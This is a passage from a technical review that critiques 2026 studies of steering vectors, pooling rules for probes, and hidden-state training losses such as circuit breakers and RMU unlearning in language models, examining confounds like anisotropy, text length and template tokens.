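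TruthfulQA is a special case because it has only two classes, true and untrue. Their means lie at equal distances on opposite sides of the grand mean, so $\delta_c\delta_c^\top$ is the same for both. Tuning usually selected $r = 1$ there, which makes these terms cancel and leaves $A_t$ equal to the difference between the two covariances. The projection then keeps directions in which true answers vary more than untrue ones, whether or not the class means differ along them. It still raised Gemma's score from 84.8 to 92.2, and removing shared confounds does not obviously explain this gain.

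### Question format in function vectors

Prompt format is another possible confound, which Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) looked for in function vectors in *Causality ≠ Invariance*. When a prompt gives examples of a task, such as "hot → cold, big → small", a few attention heads contribute heavily to continuing the pattern, and the sum of their outputs is the function vector for that task. To identify these heads, they scrambled the examples so that the pattern disappeared, inserted one head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

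The experiment covered function vectors for seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms and plurals, in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. Each combination had 50 prompts. In Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice. Within one type of question, the mean cosine between these vectors was 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B.

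Opiełka and colleagues also used a second criterion to select heads, choosing those whose outputs are similar whenever two prompts share a relation, even if the prompts' formats differ. They call the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector. In all four models, none of the top five heads by this criterion were among the top five by the first.

Each prompt in the steering test gave three examples of one relation, then two of English-to-French translation. When the first relation was antonyms and the final word was "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to the antonym, "sweet". The table shows which token gained the most probability from adding an antonym vector, in percentage points.

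| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open questions, French | "su" (start of a French antonym), +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vectors encoded the language and answer format as well as the relation. These figures are for a single prompt, but the pattern held more broadly. Concept vectors usually had weaker effects than function vectors when the formats matched, but more consistent effects when the formats differed. The shift towards French was negligible in the smaller models.

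The experiment tests the second and third links in the case of a surface feature of the prompts. It applies less directly to differences of means, because a function vector is an average with nothing subtracted. The vector therefore contains in full whatever all prompts in a format have in common, much as the shared part $m$ dominates a raw hidden state. Subtracting the average over all seven relations in the same format would cancel any part that depends only on the format.

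### Reliability across 36 behaviours

The vectors that Braun and colleagues built from seven prompt formats did use subtraction, and they steered about equally well despite their different directions. However, the way the researchers measured success may hide some effects of format. They compared only the logits of two answers, one that matches the behaviour ($y_+$) and one that does not ($y_-$):

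$$m = \text{logit}(y_+) - \text{logit}(y_-)$$

A vector that also made an opening bracket much more likely would lose nothing on this measure.

Steering increased $m$ on average but decreased it for about a third of the test prompts. The share of prompts where $m$ decreased ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours, and depended much more on the behaviour than on the prompt format. Two properties of the training data helped to predict this share.

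The first is agreement. Each training pair $i$ gives a difference $d_i = h_i^+ - h_i^-$, and agreement is high if the individual differences have a high cosine with their mean $v$. The second is separation along $v$. If the positive and negative states have means $m_+$ and $m_-$ and standard deviations $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ after projection onto $v$, the usual index is

$$d' = \frac{m_+ - m_-}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)/2}}$$

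In behaviours that steered well, the differences pointed the same way, and the two kinds of answer formed tight, separate clusters. Where steering worked badly, some differences were at right angles to the mean and the clusters overlapped. Closer agreement in direction and greater separation between clusters both correlated with larger effects and fewer failures, but they also correlated with each other, so they are not independent predictors.

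Researchers can estimate a steering vector well even when agreement is low. Suppose each difference consists of a constant part of length 1 and an unrelated part of length 3. A single difference then has a cosine of only 0.32 with the constant part, but the mean of 250 has a cosine of 0.98. Braun and colleagues found that vectors from 5 to 30 training samples varied widely, while repeated draws of 200 to 500 samples gave vectors with cosines above 0.99. Their main experiments used 250 samples, so chance differences in high-variance coordinates probably contributed little.

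The general geometry of the hidden states is also an unlikely explanation. All 36 behaviours used the same layer of the same model, so anisotropy and outlier dimensions alone cannot explain why steering fails on 3% of prompts for one behaviour and 50% for another. They could still make a weak behavioural signal harder to detect.

The contrast data are a more plausible cause. If "Yes" were the matching answer more often than "No" in the training pairs, the resulting vector could merely make "Yes" more likely, which would lower $m$ on prompts where "No" is the matching answer. A dataset might also combine several behaviours under one label, which would scatter the differences.

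*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* favours a third explanation, that many behaviours are not linear. In that case the right direction depends on the prompt, and no constant vector can work for every prompt. The scattered differences are consistent with this explanation, but also with mixed data. The studies address the second and third links by relating properties of the training states to behaviour, but they do not isolate an artifact. Their results are evidence against general geometry as the cause, but do not show whether the cause is the data or a non-linear concept.

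### A dominant direction shared by emotions

An experiment that edits the vector gives stronger evidence than a correlation between geometry and success. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026) reports such an experiment on Moshi, a speech model that can listen and talk at the same time. For each of four emotions, Kuli made a vector by playing 800 recordings by ten speakers through the model and subtracting the mean hidden state for neutral speech. Kuli then added the vector at three layers while Moshi spoke 720 emotionally neutral sentences, and a classifier scored the emotion in the audio.

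| Vector | Score for the intended emotion | Highest other emotion | Score of real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0.177 | 0.328 (happy) | 0.717 |
| Happy | 0.481 | 0.276 (surprise) | 0.633 |
| Sad | 0.650 | 0.037 (happy) | 0.448 |
| Surprise | 0.136 | 0.463 (happy) | 0.458 |

The vectors for anger and surprise made Moshi sound more happy than angry or surprised. Random vectors of the same length had little effect on the emotion scores, so the shift toward happiness was not a general effect of disturbing the hidden states. The hidden states also contained enough information to tell the emotions apart, since a probe at layer 24 distinguished anger, happiness and surprise with 68% accuracy (chance is 33%) on speakers outside its training data.

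The vectors overlapped much more than the probe results would suggest. When Kuli built them from separate halves of the speakers, two vectors for anger had a cosine of 0.65, and a vector for anger had a cosine of 0.60 with one for surprise. Sadness was clearly distinct. Vectors for different emotions were more alike when they came from the same speakers, and Kuli attributes about a third of their similarity to the speakers' voices. Some of that third may instead come from error in the neutral mean, which Kuli subtracted to form all four vectors. A voice's constant properties should cancel in that subtraction, because the same people also recorded the neutral speech.

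To isolate what the emotions share, Kuli scaled the four vectors to length one and took their first principal component without centring them. This direction $s$ accounted for 61% to 64% of their combined squared length. Kuli then kept only a fraction $\beta$ of each vector's component along it:

$$v(\beta) = v - (1-\beta)(v \cdot s)\,s$$

Removing half of the shared component raised the anger score from 0.184 to 0.288 and lowered the happiness score under the anger vector from 0.334 to 0.162. It also made Moshi's words easier to recognise. But removing all of it lowered the anger score to 0.016. The surprise score fell at every step, from 0.139 to 0.031, while sadness, which had little of the shared component, barely changed.

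Anisotropy is unlikely to have produced the shared direction, since subtracting neutral speech cancels a constant offset. An error in the neutral mean is also an unlikely cause, because it should have pulled sadness towards the other three emotions as well. The direction more likely reflects something that angry, happy and surprised speech have in common, such as high arousal. Although the direction dominates the vectors, deleting it removes part of the concept of anger.

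Kuli rescaled every edited vector to its original length, which complicates the comparison. For the three similar emotions, removing all of the shared component leaves about 34% to 46% of the length, so rescaling magnifies what remains, including any noise, two to three times.

The design directly tests the third link for a component that Kuli had already located in the vector. It covers one model and relies on a classifier, with no human listeners. Moshi also has trouble producing anger at all. The score of real angry recordings fell from 0.791 to 0.315 when Kuli had Moshi re-render them, so the vector accounts for only part of the shortfall.

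### Steering in strongly anisotropic models

None of these experiments tests whether anisotropy makes steering harder. Zeng and colleagues report both anisotropy and steering difficulty for three models, each of which generates text and images with the same weights. They built one set of vectors from sentence pairs and another from pairs of edited images, then applied each vector to both text and image generation.

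A language-model judge compared steered and unsteered outputs. The steering score is the share of outputs in which the judge detected the intended change, averaged over a range of steering strengths. Recovery is the score of a vector from the other medium divided by the score of a vector from the same medium. The table gives the results for the middle layers.

| Model | Mean cosine of random text states | Mean cosine of random image states | Score of image vectors on images | Recovery, text to image | Recovery, image to text |
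|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAR | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Liquid | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 1.29 | 0.39 |
| Emu3.5 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 1.23 | 0.59 |

UniAR is the most anisotropic of the three models, but its image vectors worked best on images and transferred best to text. The other two models had recoveries above 1 largely because their own image vectors were weak. The models also differ in size and in how they encode images, so these results don't establish that anisotropy helps, but they show that steering can work well at a mean cosine of 0.75, as one would expect if the shared offset cancels.

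Transfer between text and images is also a useful test for confounds. The emotion vectors from text made pictures look happier. These vectors may contain the difference in frequency between words such as "happy" and "sad", but that difference alone would not have this effect. The left–right vectors did not transfer from text to images or from images to text.

Other vectors had side effects on surface statistics. A vector for low image resolution made text descriptions vague and shortened them from about 65 words to 36, while other vectors of the same size left them at 57 to 73 words. The shortening was part of the vector's effect, even though the contrast data were images and so could not differ in text length.

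Similarity between the text and image vectors did not consistently predict how well steering transferred. In UniAR, concepts with more similar vectors transferred better from text to images, with a rank correlation of 0.76, but the correlation was slightly negative in the other two models. In Emu3.5, the text and image vectors for emotion had a cosine similarity of only 0.09, yet the text vector steered images at least as well as the image vector did. This fits the finding that very different vectors can have the same measured effect.

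The study measures anisotropy (the first link) and the behaviour in the third link. It does not vary the anisotropy, so it cannot establish whether anisotropy affects that behaviour.

### High curvature and high variance

Small components of a vector can matter if later layers amplify them. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, looked for such components in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. For each behaviour they chose a target token, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and defined a loss $L$ that is low when the steered model gives this token a high probability. They then estimated the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ with respect to the steering vector:

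$$H = \nabla_v^2 L \approx \alpha^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[J^\top\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)J\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the steering strength, $J$ is the Jacobian from the hidden state to the logits, and $p$ contains the model's token probabilities. The approximation leaves out a term for the curvature of the later layers. The eigenvectors $e_i$ of $H$ with the largest eigenvalues in absolute terms are the sharp directions, along which a small change to the vector has a large effect. The correction deletes the top 15:

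$$v_{\text{clean}} = v - \sum_{i=1}^{15}(e_i \cdot v)\,e_i$$

Cleaning the mean-difference vector removes only 1% to 5% of its squared length, so the cosine between the original and cleaned vectors is still above 0.97. The cleaned vector still did better than the original in all 25 comparisons of generated text, which covered sentiment, refusal, and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with users' mistakes). The largest changes were in refusal. Without steering, Qwen refused 78% of harmful requests. The original vector was meant to raise this rate but lowered it to between 36% and 44%, depending on the layer, while the cleaned vector raised it to between 88% and 98%.

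The plain vector may have failed because it was too strong. Azizi and colleagues used a strength of 5 for refusal. In a separate check on harmless prompts at layer 10, a strength of 1 increased Qwen's refusals from 4% to 16%, and at a strength of 2 it refused 53% outright. A vector that adds refusals at low strength and loses them at high strength has probably overshot. Deleting the directions the output is most sensitive to would reduce the effective strength, so a fairer comparison would give each vector its own best strength. The plain vectors also came from only 20 contrast pairs, within the range where Braun and colleagues found large variation between samples.

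Two other arguments in the paper are weaker than they appear. The first is that steering along the sharp directions alone usually pushed the output the wrong way, in 53% to 100% of cases depending on the condition. Random directions did the same in 60% to 86% of cases in most conditions, so the lower rates for the sharp directions are unremarkable.

The second argument is that the sharp component accounts for nearly all of the change in the output distribution, although it makes up only 2.6% of the squared length in one Llama vector. To test this, the researchers first stretched the component to the length of the whole vector, about six times its actual size. The better evidence is that deleting the component reduced the change by a factor of three to four.

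The experiment tests the second and third links, but for a different kind of geometry. Sharp directions depend on how later layers respond to a change, whereas anisotropy and outlier dimensions describe where the hidden states lie. To check whether the two coincide, Azizi and colleagues computed the 15 directions of highest variance over 2,000 Wikipedia passages at one layer of Qwen. The average cosine between these and the sharp directions was 0.077, about as expected for two random sets.

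Deleting the high-variance directions from the sentiment vector also made steering slightly worse at that layer. The target token's probability minus its opposite's was −0.021, compared with +0.006 after deleting the sharp directions. This was only one condition and the difference is small, so it is weak evidence on whether removing components of neutral text helps in general. Still, it suggests that the directions that dominate cosine similarity are not necessarily the ones that disrupt steering.

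## Comparisons of pooling rules and token positions

A steering vector or probe also depends on which tokens' hidden states are used to build it. The usual choices are the mean over all tokens and the last token, and different surface statistics affect each.

### How averaging encodes length

A massive activation at the first token makes the mean depend on text length, and this effect can be larger than the contribution of all other tokens combined. If the first token always has the same state, with norm 1,000, and every other state has norm 1, the first token contributes 3.3 to the mean of a 300-token text and 2.0 to that of a 500-token text, a difference of 1.3. The other tokens together contribute at most 1 to either mean, and much less if their states point in different directions.

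In a difference of means, the first token leaves the term

$$a\left(\mathbb{E}_+\!\left[\frac{1}{T}\right] - \mathbb{E}_-\!\left[\frac{1}{T}\right]\right)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in a text. The term vanishes if both contrast sets have the same distribution of lengths, but equal average lengths are not enough. If every positive text has 400 tokens, while half the negative texts have 300 and half have 500, both sets average 400 tokens and the term still has a length of 0.17.

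Leaving out the first token removes its contribution to the average regardless of sequence length. If the model also has a massive activation at the first full stop or line break, that token must be left out too. Alternatively, scaling every hidden state to length one before averaging reduces the first token's contribution to $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens.

Max pooling, which takes the largest value of each coordinate over all tokens, has related problems. If a coordinate has a large positive activation at the first token, max pooling returns that activation for every text and discards the other tokens' values. In ordinary coordinates, the maximum grows with the number of tokens. For independent, normally distributed values, it averages about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean with 300 tokens and 3.0 with 500. This shift is small, but it occurs in thousands of coordinates,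 so a probe could learn to infer text length from it.

### What the last token contains

Reading only the last token avoids averaging across tokens, but the result depends on what that token is. Suppose 55% of positive sentences and 45% of negative ones end in a full stop. The difference of means then contains a tenth of the gap between the typical hidden states for full stops and for other endings. If the full stop has a massive activation of 1,000, this adds a component of about 100 that is unrelated to the concept.

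Chat prompts end in template tokens, such as the marker that opens the assistant's turn. These tokens are the same in every prompt, so a difference of means cancels their identity and leaves only what attention has carried to them. But under mean pooling, template tokens can encode length, as the first token does, because their share of the average falls as the text gets longer. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found that template tokens made up 53% of a training example in one of their datasets, and excluded them.

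### Spread-out and concentrated evidence

Whether averaging over tokens or using only the last token detects a concept better should depend on where in the text the evidence lies. Suppose each token's projection onto the concept direction has independent noise with standard deviation 1. If the concept shifts all $T$ tokens by $\delta$, averaging keeps the shift and reduces the noise to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so the signal-to-noise ratio is $\delta\sqrt{T}$, compared with $\delta$ for the last token. If the concept shifts only the last token, averaging reduces the shift to $\delta/T$ and the ratio to $\delta/\sqrt{T}$. With 58 tokens, averaging is 7.6 times better in the first case and 7.6 times worse in the second. Real tokens are correlated, which makes both differences smaller.

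The detection results of Bajwa and Poesio follow this pattern. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using the last token, the mean over tokens, or a weighted average with learned weights. One task was to recognise high-stakes conversations, in which a mistake could do serious harm. The evidence for this is spread over the text, and examples had a median of 58 usable tokens. On conversations from a different source, the probes that used every token had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77, while both last-token probes scored 0.69.

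The order reversed for sycophancy. The replies in that dataset follow a fixed template and differ mainly near the end, where the assistant either repeats the user's false claim or corrects it. A difference of means at the last token did best on unfamiliar arithmetic questions (AUROC 0.879), and the two mean-pooled probes did worst. The learned average did nearly as well as the last token, and in one example it put 38% of its weight on the answer.

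The last-token probe may have scored best partly by detecting repetition. Every sycophantic reply repeats the user's answer, but so do the 29% of non-sycophantic training replies in which the user was right. If the arithmetic questions had a similar mix, a probe that detected only repetition would have an AUROC of $0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855$, close to the measured 0.879. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not test for this shortcut.

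The results for deception were less clear. On two held-out datasets combined, logistic regression scored 0.722 with mean pooling and 0.571 with the last token, but a difference of means at the last token scored 0.696. The effect of pooling therefore also depends on how one computes the direction.

### Nineteen rules on seventeen concepts

The largest comparison, *POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026), tested 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. The 37,693 passages come from 20 public datasets, and nearly all have 300 to 500 tokens. For seven concepts, such as hedging and causation, the negative passages are copies of the positive ones without the words that signal the concept, and the two versions differ by at most 25 tokens. For the other ten, Agarwal sampled the negative passages separately. The table gives the AUROC of a linear probe for some of the rules, averaged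 over concepts and models.

| Pooling rule | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical (mean of the means of four equal chunks) | 0.780 |
| Ten attention heads chosen for each concept | 0.773 |
| Mean | 0.770 |
| Mean of states scaled to length one | 0.769 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.766 |
| One random token | 0.765 |
| Last token | 0.764 |
| Maximum | 0.748 |
| Frequency-weighted mean without the top component | 0.606 |
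| First token | 0.502 |

The best rule leads the last token by only 0.016. Agarwal designed the study to detect differences of 0.05 on a single concept, but averaging over 17 concepts gives more precision, and Agarwal treats differences above about 0.015 as reliable. The lead is barely above that threshold. A test on ranks gives a similar result. The average rank was 4.7 for the hierarchical rule, 7.0 for the mean and 13.1 for the last token, and a difference of 8.1 was needed for significance. The difference between the hierarchical rule and the last token is just large enough to be significant, but the difference between the mean and the last token is not.

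A larger gap might be hidden in the average, because six concepts are so easy that most rules score above 0.9, and five are so hard that every rule does badly. Agarwal reports that on concepts of medium difficulty the hierarchical rule beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113. The paper's own detailed results do not support this range. For Llama, they include:

| Concept | Last token | Mean of last 4 | Mean | Hierarchical |
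|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.834 | 0.846 | 0.905 | 0.909 |
| Numerical precision | 0.963 | 0.962 | 0.977 | 0.975 |
| Frustration | 0.870 | 0.875 | 0.874 | 0.877 |
| Film-review sentiment | 0.934 | 0.911 | 0.878 | 0.898 |
| Conditionality | 0.693 | 0.748 | 0.416 | 0.492 |

The last token works better than the hierarchical rule for sentiment and much better for conditionality, the presence of words such as "if" and "unless". In Gemma, the last token is also better for conditionality, at 0.753 compared with 0.534 for the hierarchical rule, but the hierarchical rule is better for sentiment. The best rule can therefore differ between models even on the same texts.

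The conditionality result looks like an artifact of how the passages end. A conditional can occur anywhere in a passage of several hundred tokens, but in both models the score rises as the window shrinks from the last 16 tokens to the last four. The rewriting may have changed the final words or punctuation of many passages. A last-token probe would detect such a change, but averaging over the whole passage would dilute it.

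The five hardest concepts have an average AUROC of about 0.4, which Agarwal describes as near chance and attributes to models not representing these concepts well. But with 700 passages per class, chance alone would rarely move an AUROC more than 0.03 from 0.5. All five concepts use rewritten pairs, and a likely cause of the low scores is that the cross-validation separated the members of a pair. A probe trained on a positive passage and tested on its almost identical negative version will tend to score the negative version as positive. The low scores are therefore poor evidence that the models lack the concepts. Bajwa and Poesio avoided this problem by keeping pairs together in the cross-validation that chose their layers.

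These concepts also inflate the hierarchical rule's lead. In Gemma, four of them account for 0.012 of its average lead of 0.019 over the last-token rule, although both rules score below chance on all four.

Some rules also appear not to have worked as defined. For a passage of 300 to 500 tokens, the hierarchical rule's weights differ by at most about 4% between tokens, and they are identical to those of mean pooling if the token count is divisible by four. The two rules should therefore score almost the same, yet the hierarchical rule scores 0.076 higher on conditionality in Llama. The random-token rule is supposed to use a single token, but it matches mean pooling to within 0.001 on Llama's film reviews. A lead of 0.016 is too small to rely on given these discrepancies.

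The benchmark offers a check on the length problem. Scaling every state to length one removes most of the influence of an oversized first token, and it changed the average score by only 0.001, so a large first-token state probably made little difference to detection here. This may not carry over to steering, because a trained probe can ignore a coordinate that encodes length, while a difference of means includes it. Most of the passages were also similar in length.

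The frequency-weighted rule gives common tokens less weight and then projects out the first principal component, which can remove a concept along with it. Agarwal attributes the rule's poor average to the weighting, but the scores for individual concepts suggest that the projection lowered them more. In Llama, the rule scored 0.904 for toxicity, about the same as mean pooling, but for academic tone the score fell from 1.000 to 0.515. The academic-tone dataset contrasts scientific abstracts with Reddit posts, a difference so large that it probably dominates the first component.

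Agarwal concludes that the method for computing the direction matters more than pooling, because scores averaged 0.737 for the difference of means and 0.591 for a method called RepE. But this compares the best method with the worst, while the pooling gap of 0.016 is between the best rule and a common default. The gap between the best and worst pooling rules is 0.28. The other two methods for computing the direction scored within 0.032 of the difference of means.

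Vectors that detected concepts well did not steer well in this benchmark. Agarwal added each vector during generation and used a classifier to measure how much of the output expressed the concept. Most changes in this measure were within 0.05 of zero, and differences between pooling rules were about as large as the noise. The selected attention heads ranked second in detection, but in Llama and Gemma they had almost no effect or a slightly negative effect on the output. Because the vectors steered so weakly, the test provides little evidence about which pooling rule is best for steering.

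### Crowding and accuracy in Mamba

Pooling can change anisotropy without improving what one can read from the vectors. *Lost in State Space* reports a mean cosine of 0.9999 for Mamba's final states and 0.453 for mean pooling, but these figures come from only ten sentences. In the paper's test on 1,500 sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, the difference nearly disappears.

| What the vector contains | Mean cosine | Rank correlation with human ratings |
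|---|---|---|
| Output at the end of each 32-token patch | 0.9999 | 0.316 |
| Raw final state | 0.9992 | 0.281 |
| Mean of all outputs | 0.9966 | 0.236 |

The vectors with the lowest mean cosine agree least with the human ratings, so mean cosine is as poor a guide here as it is for transformer embeddings. The difference in mean cosine may partly come from punctuation. Many sentences end in a full stop, so last-token vectors often come from the same token across texts, while averaged vectors also include words that differ.

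The final state and the mean also differ in more than the pooling rule. The final state is the model's raw running memory, whereas the mean is taken over outputs that have passed through a learned projection. In a test of grammaticality, a probe on the raw state gave the same answer for all 1,043 sentences. The paper attributes this to the states being almost constant. But a probe on the same kind of state classified sentiment with 79.0% accuracy, compared with 84.4% for mean pooling, so the states do contain usable information. The failure on grammar could be a training problem, like the one Kim and colleagues found in probes on hidden states with massive activations.

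On film reviews of up to 512 tokens, averaging all outputs gave 87.2% accuracy, while a linear model that combined the patch summaries reached 73.7%. This fits the arithmetic for evidence spread over a long text, but it comes from only one test, on a model with 130 million parameters.

### Template tokens in steering

*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that token position matters for steering. The study used 400 statements to build vectors for 512 concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. Half the prompts had a prefix that evoked the concept, such as an instruction to play someone afraid of marriage, and half had none. All prompts ended in the same four template tokens. The table gives the percentage of concepts for which steering succeeded when the vector came from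 each token.

| Token | Fears | Love of a place | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Header start | 74.5 | 76.7 | 46.4 | 36.3 | 72.5 | 61.3 |
| "assistant" | 9.3 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 13.5 | 78.8 | 26.6 |
| Header end | 10.3 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 54.7 | 99.0 | 49.3 |
| Line break | 12.1 | 23.3 | 33.4 | 33.9 | 96.9 | 39.9 |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7 | 77.9 | 62.7 | 78.6 | 99.0 | 78.2 |

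Moving the token position from the start of the header to its end raised steering success for moods from 72.5% to 99.0% but cut it for fears from 74.5% to 10.3%. The header tokens are the same in both sets of prompts, so their identity cannot explain the change. More likely, attention carries different kinds of concepts to different positions. The table uses vectors from a nonlinear classifier, but Davarmanesh and colleagues saw a similar trend with four other methods, including the difference of means.

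With four tokens and 32 layers there are $4^{32}$ possible combinations, too many to test. Davarmanesh and colleagues instead choose, in each layer $\ell$, the token that pays most attention to the prefix:

$$t_\ell = \arg\max_t\; \max_p \sum_{j \in \text{prefix}} A^{(\ell)}_{t,j}(p)$$

Here $A^{(\ell)}_{t,j}(p)$ is the attention that template token $t$ pays to prefix token $j$ in prompt $p$. Choosing the token by layer raised average success to 78.2%, compared with 49.3% for the end of the header, which earlier work had used throughout. Using the best single token for each of the five concept groups would give 73.5%, so most of the gain comes from letting the position differ between groups. The exception is the experts group, where choosing by layer raised success from 54.7% to 78.6%.

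Attention to the prefix is an imperfect sign of the concept because the prefix also lengthens the prompt and adds an instruction, and the hidden state of a token that attends strongly to the prefix can reflect these changes too. Adding a neutral instruction of equal length to the other prompts would remove much of this confound. Davarmanesh and colleagues also tried choosing the token whose hidden states differed most between the two sets of prompts, but this worked less well. They suspect that some of the difference came from position, since the prefix shifts every later token.

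### Mean pooling for language vectors

Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, found that mean pooling worked clearly better than using the last token. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct worked mathematics problems in English, followed by a question in another language. To help the model switch languages, they added a vector computed by subtracting hidden states for English examples from those for the same examples in the other language. Average accuracy over 12 languages was 61.0% without steering, 65.9% with mean-pooled vectors and 59.9% with last-token vectors. Mean pooling scored higher in 11 languages and tied in Japanese.

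Kirtane and Huang suggest that the last token is sensitive to position and punctuation. Another possible explanation is the design of the examples. Only the question changes language, and the reasoning after it is in English in both versions. Most of the text near the last token is therefore the same, so little of the language difference may remain there. The mean includes the question, where the languages differ at every word.

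Mean pooling could also have captured differences in text length, because most languages need more tokens than English for the same content. If an English example has 1,000 tokens and its Thai version has 1,300, the first token in the toy model contributes 1.0 to the English mean and 0.77 to the Thai mean. Kirtane and Huang did not control for length directly, but another of their experiments makes it an unlikely source of the gain. They steered each language with the vector of the most distant language, scaled to the same size. That vector should contain a similar length component, yet accuracy was 62.1%, no better than the 62.4% for random vectors. Vectors from the most closely related language reached 63.6%. The gain therefore seems to come mainly from the language itself.

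## Training experiments with losses on hidden states

Steering leaves a model's weights unchanged, so removing a flawed vector restores the original model. Training with a loss on hidden states changes the weights, so if an artifact influences the gradient, its effects can remain in the model after training.

### Four kinds of loss

Two of the best-known methods date from 2024. Circuit breakers, by Zou and colleagues, fine-tune a model until its hidden states on harmful text no longer resemble the original ones. Simko, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, give the loss as

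$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CB}} = \alpha\,\|h_b - h_b'\|^2 + \beta\,\max\left(0, \cos(h_h, h_h')\right)$$

where $h$ is the original model's state, $h'$ is the new one, and the subscripts mark benign and harmful text. The first term keeps benign states in place. The second reaches zero once a harmful state is at right angles to its original. RepBend, a successor from 2025, replaces the cosine with Euclidean distance and also makes harmful states resemble each other. Distance has no upper limit, so this loss can fall forever, and Simko and colleagues note that training needs careful stopping rules.

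RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, is the other method from 2024. Li and colleagues designed it to remove dangerous knowledge, for example about biological weapons. It pushes the states of a "forget set" towards a scaled random vector $cu$ and holds the states of an ordinary "retain set" near their original values $h^{o}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\sum_t \|h_t - cu\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\sum_t \|h_t - h_t^{o}\|^2$$

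Two losses from 2026 have other purposes. The Safety-Direction Penalty of Zhu and colleagues is meant to stop fine-tuning on reasoning data from weakening a model's refusals. It adds to the usual next-token loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ the squared movement along a safety direction $r_\ell$, averaged over a set $M$ of layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDP}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\gamma}{|M|}\sum_{\ell \in M}\left[(h_\ell' - h_\ell)\cdot r_\ell\right]^2$$

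To improve mathematical reasoning, Wang and colleagues add their loss on the states of correct solutions to an ordinary reinforcement-learning loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\left(1 - \operatorname*{mean}_{i<j}\,\cos(h_i, h_j)\right)$$

The circuit-breaker loss pushes the cosine between a harmful text's original and new hidden states toward zero, which is a strict target when even unrelated texts have similar states. If unrelated texts have a cosine of 0.9, replacing the harmful text's state with that of an unrelated harmless text would remove only a tenth of the loss. To remove all of it, the state has to leave the region where ordinary text lies, for instance by changing the part that all texts share. This may help explain why models with circuit breakers tend to answer harmful prompts with incoherent text, but it is an inference from the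 formula.

Simko and colleagues propose a loss based on relative distances instead. It requires each harmful state to be closer, by a set margin, to the average of the new harmful states than to its own original. On Llama 3 8B, this lowered the success rate of input-embedding attacks from 29% to 5%. With Euclidean distances, the model can satisfy this condition by shifting all harmful states by the same vector, which moves them away from their originals without changing their distances to their average. The model then only needs a cue for when to apply the shift. The benign examples were multi-turn chats and the harmful ones came from collections of jailbreak prompts, so format could serve as a cue alongside harmfulness.

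### RMU's target and the first token

RMU's target is less random than it sounds. According to Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, each entry of $u$ comes from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and the vector is then scaled to length one. All the entries are positive, so for two such vectors with many coordinates,

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(u, u')] \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}[u_i]\,\mathbb{E}[u_i']}{\mathbb{E}[u_i^2]} = \frac{1/4}{1/3} = 0.75$$

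RMU's targets all have a cosine of about 0.87 with the vector whose entries are all equal, whereas vectors with independent entries centred on zero would have an expected cosine of 0 with it. RMU runs with different random seeds therefore push states in largely the same direction.

Massive activations could also distort RMU's gradient. With the state lengths used earlier (2,557 for the first token and 13 for the others) and a short target, the first of 256 tokens supplies more than 99% of the initial forget loss. If the first token is the special start token, its state is the same in every text, so the forget term pulls it towards $cu$ while the retain term holds it in place, and no change of weights can satisfy both. The size of this effect depends on the layer and on whether the implementation skips the first token.

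### Which directions unlearning changes

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, tested directly whether unlearning losses follow the geometry of the hidden states. They studied RMU, MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of feed-forward blocks to be perpendicular to their original values, and two losses on the model's output text. By contrast, Simko and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues evaluate their losses mainly by attack success, harmful answers or accuracy, and do not test the effect of removing the mean or the high-variance directions from the loss.

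The experiment has three steps. Xiao and colleagues first computed the principal components $v_k$ of the feed-forward outputs in Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set. They then measured how much of the change from unlearning lay along each component. Finally, they fine-tuned the unlearned model on related material and measured how much of the change this reversed:

$$\text{recovery}_k = \frac{(h_u - h_r)\cdot v_k}{(h_u - h_o)\cdot v_k}$$

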